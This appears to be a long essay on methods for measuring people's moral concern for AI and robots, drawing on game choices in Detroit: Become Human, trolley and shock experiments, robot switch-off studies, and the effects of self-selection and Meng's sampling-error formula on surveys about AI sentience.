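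Recordings would also show whether and when a game gives moral feedback. A label shown before a choice can influence that choice. Players see a notice that Hank approves only after they choose, so it can influence only later choices, or the same choice on a replay. Researchers could compare early scenes with later ones to see whether players increasingly choose what Hank likes, though the scenes also differ in other ways.

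Strategy guides list many of the rewards, so coders who classify the decisions in *Detroit*, as Holl planned to, could also record whether sparing the android gains or loses the player a trophy, an ally or information. If players spare androids about as often when they lose something in the game by doing so as when they don't, rewards probably explain little. Choices that go against the rewards are even more informative than choices with no rewards attached. Chloe's scene has rewards on both sides.

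The recorded reason is probably the most valuable of the four. The other conditions remove particular distortions, but a first-time player with no meter and nothing to gain could still be acting as Connor or as an idealised self. Asking for reasons brings back some of the weaknesses of questionnaires. Formosa and colleagues warn that players may invent justifications afterwards, and a player who wanted the trophy may prefer to say they felt sorry for Chloe. Asking straight after the choice would at least give players less time to forget their reasons. Quantic Dream already puts survey questions in the menu of *Detroit*, so it could ask players who spared Chloe whether they did so because she could feel, because Connor would have refused, because they wanted Hank's approval or because they were curious about what would happen.

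## Choices without real consequences

Even players who choose entirely as themselves lose nothing real when they spare an android and hurt nobody when they shoot one. Their choices are therefore open to hypothetical bias, the difference between what people choose when nothing follows and what they choose when something does. This bias can make players look kinder than they would be in a real situation, because kindness requires no sacrifice, but it can also make them look crueller, because there is no victim.

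Suppose that a person gives the weight *H* to a harm that someone else will suffer and *M* to what it would cost to prevent it. In real life, the person prevents the harm if *H* is greater than *M*. In an imagined case either weight may shrink, so the person prevents the harm if

*f* × *H* > *g* × *M*,

where *f* and *g* are the fractions of each weight that remain.

Tess has an *H* of 6 and an *M* of 10, so in real life she keeps her money. In a questionnaire, the harm still seems bad (*f* is 0.8) but imaginary money hardly tempts her (*g* is 0.1), so she says she would pay, which makes her look kinder than she is. Joel has an *H* of 50 and an *M* of 10, and would never kick a real dog to win a trophy. In a game, the dog is only a drawing (*f* is 0.1) but the trophy is real (*g* is 1), so he kicks it and looks crueller than he is.

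### Money, mice and a virtual footbridge

Some of the best-known comparisons of stated and actual moral choices involve people and mice, so they are evidence about the method but not direct evidence about AI.

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 volunteers £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, a volunteer could spend up to £1 to weaken or prevent an electric shock to someone they had just met, and then watched that person's hand on video. The experimenters multiplied whatever money was left by up to ten, so a volunteer could hope for as much as £200. The other person was actually working for the experimenters, and the videos were old recordings. Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

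The readers kept £1.53 on average, while the volunteers in the real version kept £12.52. All of the volunteers kept some of the money, compared with 7% of the readers. Of 88 other people who predicted the result, 74% wrongly thought that people would do less harm when the choice was real.

However, the two groups faced slightly different questions. The description asked readers whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money, whereas the volunteers could compromise in every round. The readers' average and spread are almost exactly what we would see if 24 of them gave up everything and two kept everything. A reader willing to give up £8 but not £20 had no obvious way to say so. Some of the gap may therefore come from the form of the question rather than the lack of stakes.

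A follow-up experiment supports this suspicion. Fifteen people met the other person, felt a sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds, but knew that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the volunteers with real money. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a difference of about £3, but the gap between readers and volunteers was £11. In two less detailed versions, the amounts kept fell in between. FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that a richer context brings hypothetical choices closer to real ones.

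This is encouraging for games, since a player who has spent hours with Kara has far more context than someone reading a paragraph about a robot. But the totals could be similar even if people's motives differed. People in the imaginary version may have kept the money because they knew nobody would get hurt, a reason the volunteers didn't have.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, found that people were more likely to limit total harm when the choice seemed real. Each of 192 students entered a laboratory with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter said that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, whatever the student chose. Of these students, 16% let the five take the shock, while 34% of another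 83 students, who only read about the situation, said they would.

Whether the students behaved better in the laboratory depends on one's ethics. Someone who thinks it wrong to hurt an uninvolved mouse would say they behaved worse. The experiment shows that stakes can change a choice, but "kinder" and "less kind" don't describe the change very well.

Not all the students fully believed the shocks were real, either. On average, they were 55% sure that no shocks would follow. Only 12 were certain, and most of them still felt uncomfortable. Leaving out the sceptics didn't change the main results, but the study compares responses to an imagined shock with responses to a possible one.

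Before facing the mice, all the students had answered ten hypothetical dilemmas. Their answers predicted what students said they would do about imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what students did in the laboratory. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that such dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. Evans and Brandt then tested whether the dilemmas predicted imagined choices better than real ones, and found no significant difference. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and acknowledged that the study had too few participants for that test. The dilemmas may therefore predict real and imagined choices about equally well. Plunkett and Greene (2019), whose reanalysis of the data favoured the dilemmas, still agreed that studying hypothetical judgments cannot replace studying real decisions.

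Students with more empathy for animals felt worse during the real dilemma, but were no more or less likely to press the button. Mice would suffer either way and empathy doesn't favour either cage, so this result doesn't show that empathy has no influence on behaviour. In the robot item in *Absurd Trolley Problems*, by contrast, sympathy for robots clearly favours one track.

The experiment closest to a game is in *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016). In virtual reality, 20 people stood on a footbridge behind a large man while a trolley headed for five others. They could stop it by using a joystick to push the man off, and 14 (70%) did. Of another 20 people who read the dilemma instead, four called pushing acceptable and two said they would do it.

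This 60-point gap is a difference between reading about a fiction and acting in one. It isn't hypothetical bias as defined above, because nothing was at stake in either version. The virtual people shouted for help, which may have made their deaths harder to ignore. A voice also told participants that they could push the man and that, if they were going to, they should do it now. They had just practised pushing an object in a warm-up task, and some may have just repeated the motion. With 20 people, the margin of error on the 70% is about 20 points, though a second study with different participants found the same pattern.

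People can thus respond very differently to the same dilemma in a game and on a questionnaire, even when neither response has consequences. Francis and colleagues call the virtual choices moral actions, but their experiment can't show which response is closer to what people would do on a real bridge.

### Newer dilemmas with real stakes

The mouse study is open to objection because its victims were mice and its shocks were open to doubt, and later researchers have used human victims. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 people decided whether a real, painful shock should go to two people or to a third person instead. Participants had answered traditional dilemmas beforehand, and their answers "moderately predict" what they did. Bostyn, one of the researchers, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.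 Both descriptions are more favourable to hypothetical questions than the mouse study was.

Participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. The rest chose the same way twice, yet Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second. This can happen when one option is popular. If 80% of people chose it each time, and their two choices were unrelated, 68% would still make the same choice twice. Likewise, if most players of a game spared an android twice, that would not show that any of them had a settled view.

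*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) replaced the people on the tracks in trolley problems with other participants' $1 bonuses. The 301 participants each made 15 choices, knowing that one, selected at random, could determine whether others received their bonuses. They had answered ordinary trolley problems four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently minimised deaths were more likely to minimise lost bonuses, and those who had failed to act when acting would save more people were more likely to do the same when bonuses were at stake. The evidence for other kinds of choice was weaker. But if hypothetical answers still have some predictive value after four years, they must partly reflect something stable about the person, as a measure of attitudes should.

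Personality traits such as callousness and faith in humanity predicted participants' hypothetical choices but mostly failed to predict their real ones. A questionnaire that correlates well with choices in a game may therefore correlate poorly with behaviour when choices have real consequences.

In Dickinson's experiment, a choice could cost other people their bonuses but never the chooser's own, and Bostyn's participants never risked a shock themselves, whatever they chose. Only FeldmanHall and colleagues made people pay to be kind. This difference affects which of the four readings of a percentage an experiment can support. An experiment with a real victim can test whether people take a harm seriously, but it can test their readiness to make a sacrifice only if the choice requires a real one.

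The kind of stakes may matter as well. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had compared real and hypothetical trolley problems before the mouse study. In one of their experiments, the choices affected how many meals a charity gave to children. Bostyn and Roets object that the children would have received no extra meals without the experiment, so participants could only reduce a benefit. They suggest that this may explain why some results differ from those with the mice. If so, hypothetical bias might differ between choices about deleting a happy AI and choices about hurting one.

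### Switching off a robot that objects

When the potential victim is a machine, researchers can make the act real without deceiving anyone about shocks, because the robot is in the room and has a working switch. The harm is still uncertain, because most people doubt that the robot can suffer.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told each participant, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao begged 43 of them to leave it on and said it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 (30%) left it on, compared with one of the other 42.

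The plea clearly made a difference, but 70% of those who heard it still switched Nao off, or tried to. Participants didn't have to pay or stay longer to leave it on, so the choice made by the other 30% is closer to being kind in a game, where players lose nothing by it, than to making a sacrifice. Some of them felt sorry for Nao or didn't want to act against its will, and only these reasons suggest concern for the robot itself. Others were curious whether it would go on talking, worried about pressing the wrong thing, or noted that they had a free choice.

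Horstmann and colleagues also measured how long people waited before trying to switch Nao off. Half the participants had met a chatty Nao that joked and said it was looking forward to its birthday, and the other half had met a machine-like one that only recorded their answers.

| Nao's manner | Average wait after a plea | Average wait without a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
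| Machine-like | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

People waited longest before switching off the impersonal robot that begged. If waiting measured moral concern, they should have waited longest for the friendly robot that begged. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression participants had formed, in which case the extra seconds partly reflect confusion. A few very slow people probably also raised the average, since waits in that group varied enormously. The averages also leave out everyone who never tried to switch Nao off, who may have been the most reluctant.

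The plea slowed people with relatively positive attitudes to robots but made no significant difference to those with very negative ones. This is some evidence that hesitation reflects attitudes and not only confusion. But the questionnaire measured unease, for instance whether respondents would feel paranoid talking to a robot, and someone can be at ease with a machine they regard as a tool.

Earlier experiments by Bartneck and colleagues, summarised by Horstmann and colleagues, show how much people's feelings about robots can differ from their actions. In one, people hesitated three times as long to switch off a robot that had been agreeable and intelligent in a cooperative game, which Bartneck and colleagues took as a sign that the robot seemed alive. In another, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants gave a robot electric shocks when it made mistakes. All of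 them went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in Milgram's corresponding experiment with a human victim. Many still showed compassion for the robot and discomfort. In a third, everyone obeyed when told to smash a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed while doing it.

In the shock experiment, participants treated the robot worse than a person while feeling sorry for it. This seems to be evidence that they didn't grant it moral status, but an experimenter was giving the orders, and they may have assumed that nobody would design a robot to feel pain. Their compassion could be a reaction to the robot's behaviour, like the hurt some viewers felt when they watched a robot lose its legs. The laughter in the hammer experiment may likewise have been either amusement or a release of tension.

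Karpus and colleagues (2021) had people play economic games for real money with human or AI partners. Players expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they exploited its cooperation more. This suggests that people feel less bound by fairness towards a machine, but it doesn't show that they deny moral status to every possible machine. An AI partner doesn't need money, so a player who would never torture a sentient AI might see nothing wrong in taking its winnings. People owe fairness only to those who can lose something by unfair treatment, and many players presumably think that a program can't lose anything.

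A robot experiment aimed at moral status would require participants to give something up to spare the robot. Suppose leaving Nao on meant staying for another 15 minutes without pay. One group hears Nao say that it is scared, and another hears it say that a restart will inconvenience the technician. If 12% of the first group and 10% of the second stayed, concern for the robot would explain at most about two percentage points of the first group's 12%, even if 30% had left Nao on when they didn't have to stay longer. Researchers would also need to ask whether participants believed Nao was scared, since anyone who didn't believe it would have no reason to stay for the robot's sake.

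### Freeing Chloe from the menu

*Detroit* contains one choice with a small consequence outside the story. A different Chloe from the one Connor can shoot welcomes players in the main menu, comments on their decisions and asks them survey questions. After a player finishes the game, she asks to leave. The player can let her go or keep her and erase her memory. If she goes, the menu is empty the next time the player starts the game.

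Quantic Dream's *How Chloe Became Human* (2021) says that "a large majority" let Chloe go, without giving a percentage. David Cage took this as proof that the studio had given players an emotional stake in her. But many players then complained that she had really disappeared. Quantic Dream's co-chief executive, Guillaume de Fondaumière, asked in a Twitter poll whether players who had freed her would like a new Chloe. They overwhelmingly said yes, and the studio promised one in the next update, while the original would stay free. In Cage's later, slightly different account, the update let Chloe herself come back after a while.

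The complaints suggest that Chloe's absence was a real loss, if a small one, unlike the consequences of most choices in games. They also suggest that many players hadn't expected it. A player who thinks the menu will return to normal isn't agreeing to give anything up, so the "large majority" can't be read as the share of people willing to lose a companion for an android's sake. Some players may also have freed Chloe only because they didn't want to wipe her memory, and might have kept her if she could have stayed as she was.

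The demand for a new Chloe is harder to reconcile with a belief that androids deserve freedom. If it was wrong to keep the first Chloe in a menu, it should be wrong to keep a second one there. A player could reply that the new Chloe hadn't asked to leave, but the first hadn't either until the end of the game. Most of these players probably saw the first Chloe's departure as a moving end to a story and then missed her company.

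The update created a natural experiment. Freeing Chloe emptied the menu permanently before the update, but only temporarily after it. If Quantic Dream kept dated records, it could compare players who finished the game before and after the change. A large rise in the share who freed her would suggest that the prospect of losing her permanently had deterred some players. The comparison would work best among players who already knew what would happen, because the prospect can't deter players who are unaware of it. Later buyers may also differ from the fans who bought the game at release.

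Chloe's departure also affects the survey. Some questions become available only after the player finishes the game, and she no longer asks them once she has gone. Players can still find these questions in a separate menu, but those who kept her are more likely to see them. If players who keep Chloe also think differently about androids, the answers to these questions will over-represent their views.

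### Studying attitudes to machines that don't exist yet

Hypothetical choices are the only way to measure conditional status, the belief that an AI would matter if it could feel, because nobody can offer participants a machine that everyone agrees is sentient and ask them to pay for its comfort. Asking them to spend real money on today's AI can also mislead. Ines, who thought there was a 2% chance that her chatbot felt anything, would probably pay nothing to protect it. Her refusal is good evidence of what she would do now, but she might still pay a lot to protect a machine that she was sure could feel, so it is poor evidence of what she would do in that case.

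But the defence doesn't extend to whether people would give something up for existing systems. Researchers could give people a $5 bonus and let them spend part of it to stop abusive messages from reaching a chatbot. A second group could pay to stop the same messages from reaching a program that only counts words. If people paid more for the chatbot, the difference would be a rough measure of concern for it, although some of them might just dislike abuse that sounds like a conversation. Asking participants how likely they think the chatbot is to feel anything would help separate those who doubt that it feels from those who don't care.

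Researchers might try to estimate the bias in choices about future machines from choices about animals. They could ask some people whether they would give up $5 to make a laboratory mouse more comfortable, and give others the actual choice. If 60% said yes but 30% paid, researchers could halve the share who say they would make a similar sacrifice for an AI. This would be only slightly better than taking the answers at face value, because the studies with money and mice show that the effect of real stakes depends on the choice. People may also imagine a mouse's discomfort more accurately than a machine's.

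Comparisons between hypothetical choices are safer to rely on than the percentages themselves. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online task in which people imagined earning money for electric shocks to themselves or a stranger. They chose the option with fewer shocks and less money on 46% of trials when the stranger would be shocked, and on 37% when they themselves would be. Although the shocks were imaginary, the task reproduced a pattern found in earlier research. Similarly, if players spare a pleading android more often than a silent one, the plea probably matters outside the game too.

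Even rankings can change with the setting. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) found that an effect of the decision-maker's role reversed when they moved a trolley problem into a more familiar situation. Charging players to spare an android could also reverse a ranking. Suppose that 80% of players spare a pleading android and 60% spare a silent one when doing so costs nothing. If sympathy for the pleading android is widespread but weak, a $5 charge might reduce those shares to 10% for the pleading android and 20% for the silent one.

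Asking people to explain their choices is also useful when nothing is at stake, because their reasons show which considerations they recognise. In Bostyn's experiment with human victims, some participants left the shock with the pair because those two had each other, while the third person would suffer alone. Others wanted to take turns. An imagined version could reveal the same reasons if it let people explain themselves, but it can't show how much each reason would influence them if acting on it required a sacrifice.

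For that reason, the share of players who spare an android in *Detroit* doesn't show how much money or convenience they would give up for a real one. The 88% of Lagrange's players who spared the Chloe in Connor's story might all give up £20 for a real android like her, or none of them might give up even £1. Nor does it show what they would accept from a government or a company. A player who frees every android in the game might still reject higher taxes to protect real androids, or a slower assistant that is allowed to refuse work.

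## Which people and countries are counted

Even if players' choices showed exactly what they would do for a real machine, the published percentage would describe only the people in the data, who were not randomly sampled from the population. They chose to take part, and this self-selection distorts the result if their reasons for taking part are related to their answers. For example, people who like stories about androids may be more likely both to buy *Detroit* and to spare its androids.

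### Layers of selection

The world statistics for an android scene include only people who own the game, play it online so that Quantic Dream receives their choices, and get as far as that scene. Researchers can learn a player's age or opinions only if the player also answers questions about themselves.

Small tendencies at each layer add up. Suppose half of all adults would spare the android if they played the scene, and these sparers are 1.2 times as likely as everyone else to own the game. Suppose the same ratio applies to playing online, reaching the scene and answering a questionnaire, each time among people who got through the previous layer. The world statistic, after the first three layers, would be 63%. Among players who also answered the questionnaire, the share would be 67%, because sparers would be about 2.1 times as likely as others to get that far.

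The effects of these layers can also cancel out. For example, people who worry a lot about technology might be more concerned about how we treat machines, but also more likely to play offline.

Later stages of selection are easier to check than earlier ones. Quantic Dream could compare the early choices of players who stopped halfway with those of players who finished, but it has no such data for people who never bought the game.

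### The Moral Machine's visitors

The best-documented example is the Moral Machine, although none of its potential victims was a machine. About 2.3 million people used it between June 2016 and December 2017. It was available only in English until November 2016 and in ten languages by March 2017. News of it spread mostly by word of mouth, but also through the YouTubers PewDiePie and jacksepticeye, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Both are best known for videos in which they play games, so their viewers may resemble the audience for *Detroit* more than the general public.

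After judging 13 dilemmas, visitors could fill in an optional form about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues had complete forms from 492,921 people, about a fifth of all visitors. Scientific American reports that men outnumbered women by roughly three to one and that the most common age was 18. Most had been to college.

Not everyone filled in the form, so the people who did may have differed from the rest. Awad and colleagues could check this because the website recorded everyone's choices, whether or not they filled it in. The nine preferences had the same direction and order among people who completed the form as in the full data, so this selection probably introduced little bias.

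To check whether the makeup of their sample affected the results, Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers of visitors from the United States, using census figures on gender, age, income and education. Reweighting counts people from under-represented groups more heavily. If women are a quarter of a sample but half of the population, each woman's answer counts as two and each man's as two thirds. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the very weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

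This is some reassurance about the ranking of the preferences, at least in one country. But reweighting changes a result only if the groups it rebalances answer differently, and the visitors' characteristics had little to do with their choices. Men, for example, were only slightly less inclined than women to save female characters. Reweighting would therefore barely have changed the result even if the sample was badly biased in some other way. Suppose that people who enjoy puzzles are more likely both to visit the site and to save the larger group. Giving more weight to the 60-year-old women who visited would not correct this bias, because they too would be more likely to enjoy puzzles than other women their age.

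### How wrong a large sample can be

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample, random or not. Let *N* be the number of people in the population and *n* the number who took part. Let *G* be 1 for each person who would spare the android and 0 for everyone else, including people who never play. Let *R* be 1 for people in the data and 0 for the rest. Then

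sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between *R* and *G* across the whole population, and *σ* is the standard deviation of *G*, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The error equals the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*, the share of the population who took part. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so the covariance is *ρ* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × *σ*. Dividing by *f* turns the middle term into √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which equals √((*N* − *n*)/*n*).

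Meng calls the three terms data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review that restates the formula, describes data quality as the only one an analyst can control. Random sampling controls it by keeping *ρ* close to zero. In a population of 250 million, the size of *ρ* would typically be about 0.00006 with random sampling, but nothing keeps it that small when people select themselves.

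Take a population of 250 million adults, and 1.5 million players, the number Holl gives for *Detroit*'s first ten weeks. Suppose that the population is evenly split, so that *σ* is 0.5, and that *ρ* is 0.02. The error is

0.02 × √(248.5 million/1.5 million) × 0.5 = 0.129,

or about 13 percentage points. The game would report that 63% spare the android when the true figure for adults is 50%. A random sample of only about 15 people would typically be just as accurate.

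The usual margin of error would still be less than a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the formula to a poll on the 2024 US presidential election and likewise predicts that the true value will fall outside the usual confidence interval when a large sample has this kind of bias. In the android example, the true value is more than 300 standard errors from the reported one, while the usual interval extends about two in each direction.

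The figure of 15 people depends heavily on the assumed correlation. Even a *ρ* of 0.02 means that 0.75% of sparers are in the data, compared with 0.45% of everyone else, so sparers are 1.7 times as likely to take part. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 election, meaning that Trump supporters were less likely to report their preference. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. If the android example had a *ρ* of 0.005, its error would be about three points, and its 1.5 million players would be equivalent to about 240 randomly chosen people. The correlation for a game could well be larger, because game studios try to sell games, whereas election researchers try to represent voters.

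Adding players might reduce the error only slowly, or not at all. If *ρ* stayed at 0.02, the studio would need 25 million players, a tenth of all adults, to reduce the error to three points. If sparers instead remained 1.7 times as likely as others to play, the error would stay at about 13 points however many people joined, and *ρ* would rise.

Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the game's own data, because everyone in the data took part. Meng could estimate it for the election once the votes had been counted. No such count exists for attitudes to androids, so researchers would need another benchmark, which they could get by paying a random sample of adults to play one scene. With 400 players, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, provided that people who refused would have chosen much as the others did. That benchmark would correct only for who takes part. The formula assumes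 that the recorded answers can be trusted, so it doesn't account for players who spare an android to earn a trophy.

### Why matching on age and sex was not enough

A comparison of two surveys suggests that selection effects can be large for attitudes to AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared answers to the same questions from 1,099 US adults recruited through Ipsos and 1,510 recruited through Prolific in late 2024. The Prolific sample was recruited with the site's "Representative Sample" option, which fills quotas for a few characteristics such as age and sex, but the two samples still gave significantly different answers on 82% of the items.

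| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believe that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Believe that sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Average score for moral concern about AI | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Have no religion, or are atheist or agnostic | 22% | 36% |

The quotas worked, since both samples were close to the census on age and sex. But the Prolific users were more educated, more liberal and much more familiar with AI than the Ipsos sample, and only 6% of them had incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 39% in the census.

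Correcting for these differences as well would not have solved the problem. The demographic characteristics and experiences with AI that Pauketat and colleagues measured explained only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern, so most of it came from something the survey had not asked about. Based on the measured differences, Prolific users would be expected to score about 0.2 points higher than the Ipsos sample on a set of questions about how people should treat sentient AI, but they scored about 0.2 points lower. Adjusting for those differences would have roughly doubled the gap on these questions.

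Standard measures of precision also failed to reveal the problem. Pauketat and colleagues put the effective sample size after weighting at 1,023 for Ipsos and 1,269 for Prolific. The Prolific sample is better by that measure, but effective sample size reflects only the precision lost by weighting some people more than others, not bias.

These results are also a reason to be cautious about guessing which way games are biased. In these surveys, people with more exposure to AI, such as through reading, films and chatbots, tended to show more moral concern for it, but the sample with more exposure showed less concern overall. Players of *Detroit* could similarly be less sympathetic to machines than the public is, even if people who enjoy android stories are generally more sympathetic.

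If the Ipsos figure for the ban is correct, people who did not support it were about 1.5 times as likely as supporters to be in the Prolific sample. Equally strong selection among players would make a true 50% appear as about 59%. An estimate from the 1.5 million players would then be about as accurate as one from 28 randomly chosen people, so the assumed *ρ* of 0.02 is high but not absurd.

However, the Ipsos sample is also an imperfect benchmark. Pauketat and colleagues call it nationally representative because it matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, but its members came from online panels, which people join voluntarily. It is probably closer to the public than the Prolific sample. The two samples differ, but we can't tell from comparing them how far either is from the public.

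### Three groups of countries

The Moral Machine had visitors from 233 countries and territories, but only 130 had at least 100 respondents, with totals ranging from 101 to 448,125. A worldwide total of decisions therefore mostly describes the countries with the most visitors. To compare countries, Awad and colleagues calculated the nine preferences separately for each one and used an algorithm to group countries with similar results.

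| Group | Examples | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | Stronger preference for humans over pets than in the Southern group |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young; weaker preference for high-status people |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some French-influenced territories | Much weaker preference for humans over pets; stronger preference for the young, women and fit people |

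The names are only rough guides. Czechs answered like Latin Americans and Sri Lankans like western Europeans, as Scientific American notes.

The result about pets is the most relevant to machines because it concerns how much people value nonhumans compared with humans. But it doesn't show that people in the Southern group would also be the most generous to robots. Someone may value a dog highly because it is alive and feels pain, but believe that a robot is not alive and feels nothing.

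Awad and colleagues also found that the preferences varied with features of the countries:

- People in more individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving more lives, and people in more collectivistic cultures had a weaker preference for the young.
- People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harsher towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.
- People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.
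- People in countries where women had better health and survival prospects favoured female characters more.

Countries culturally closer to the United States tended to have preferences closer to those of Americans. The correlations were all between about 0.3 and 0.5, so they leave most of the variation between countries unexplained.

Awad and colleagues take the correlations as support for the data's external validity, despite self-selection. The correlations do count against the idea that visitors were the same sort of young man everywhere, with the same views. But they give little evidence about whether any country's percentages are right. If visitors in every country were ten percentage points more likely than other people there to save the larger group, every country's percentage would be wrong, but the differences between countries and the correlations would be the same.

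Selection may also differ between countries. A wide range of people in a rich country can easily find and use the site, but where few people have fast internet or speak one of its ten languages, visitors are probably wealthier and more educated than their neighbours. A correlation between national income and a moral preference could then partly reflect who uses the site in each country. Reweighting the US sample cannot rule this out for other countries.

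### Cooperating with AI in Japan and the United States

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about AI in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. They had 600 people in Japan play the economic games from their earlier experiment, again with either a human or an AI, and compared their choices with those of 604 people who had played in the United States.

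In the trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. This choice is especially informative because the second player already knows that the first has cooperated, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player decides without knowing the other's choice.

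| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |

In the trust game, Americans were 41 points less likely to repay an AI's trust than a human's, but the difference in Japan was ten points and not statistically significant. People in Japan also felt guiltier about taking advantage of an AI, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

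Karpus and colleagues describe this exploitation of AI as "absent in Japan", which is a stronger claim than their data support. By their own calculation, the experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed there. There is much stronger evidence that the effect is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect did not differ significantly between the two countries.

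The participants were also self-selected, since the researchers recruited them through an online job site. Of the participants, 69% were men, and the average age was 45. Only 600 of the 1,163 people who logged in finished. Some failed a comprehension test, and others left or had no partner. The choices date from the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so attitudes in Japan may have changed since.

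It is unclear whether the Japanese participants cooperated because they thought the AI had moral status. Karpus and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel emotions. But they also suggest that participants may have worried about their reputation or imagined a person who would benefit from the AI's winnings, although the AI's points were worth nothing to anyone. Someone with either motive might still think that an AI's own interests don't matter.

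### Switzerland and the world

Researchers can ask about moral status directly in a survey, but the results also depend on who answers. In *Between Adoption and Doubt*, Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024) surveyed students at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland. The students were reluctant to attribute moral worth or rights to AI, although one in five would ask it for moral advice. Schenk and colleagues call the survey a census, but inviting everyone at a university doesn't remove selection if only some people reply. Even if every student had replied, the results wouldn't have shown what other Swiss people thought.

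Schenk and Müller (2025), in *Earning Their Rights!*, studied which entities people think deserve moral rights, using both a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach) and a large random sample from Switzerland. Using both helps because a convenience sample can misestimate how many people would grant AI rights and still show what makes them more willing to do so. If the same property of an AI raises support by a similar amount in both samples, the effect is unlikely to be specific to the people who were easy to reach. Researchers could do the same for games by showing a random sample two versions of a scene and checking whether the difference in responses matches the difference among ordinary players.

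Covering the whole world is much harder. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, runs a series of online surveys about AI called the Global Dialogues. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries and describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe".

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested how closely the participants match the world's population. Their score is

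1 − ½ × Σ|*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|,

where *pᵢ* is a group's share of the sample and *qᵢ* its share of the population. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0.6 means that 40% of the sample would have to move to other groups to produce one. The average scores were 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country. For groups defined by country, gender and age together, the average was only 0.34.

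The last score is low partly because there are 2,699 such groups and only about 1,000 people in each round. Even an ideal sample of that size would score about 0.79, and large, carefully drawn surveys that cover only some countries score below 0.22. Still, the participants can fairly be called representative by gender, but not by their mix of countries and ages.

Reweighting can correct some of this, but it makes estimates less precise. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 5% of a sample of 1,000, weighting it up to 20% leaves estimates about as precise as those from a random sample of 680. Reweighting cannot correct for groups with no participants at all. Hadfield and Konya also warn that a sample with a high score can still be biased if the people who take part are unusual for their group, as happened on Prolific.

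The largest regional differences deserve particular caution. CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* asked about a statement that AI will always seem "a well-oiled machine" and is not conscious. Agreement was 93–100% in Arabic-speaking regions and 19–22% in Southern European ones. Some of the groups were probably very small, since agreement reached 100%. If 93% of a region's people agreed, a random sample of 20 would be unanimous about a quarter of the time, but a sample of 200 almost never would be.

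Small groups alone can't explain a gap of more than 70 points, so the participants from these regions very likely reacted differently. But the statement combines a comparison with a denial, so a person in Spain might be sure AI isn't conscious and still reject the statement because a chatbot doesn't seem like a well-oiled machine. CIP also reports that 36.3% of "the global public" had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. That question has a similar problem, since a person can feel understood by an AI without thinking it is conscious.

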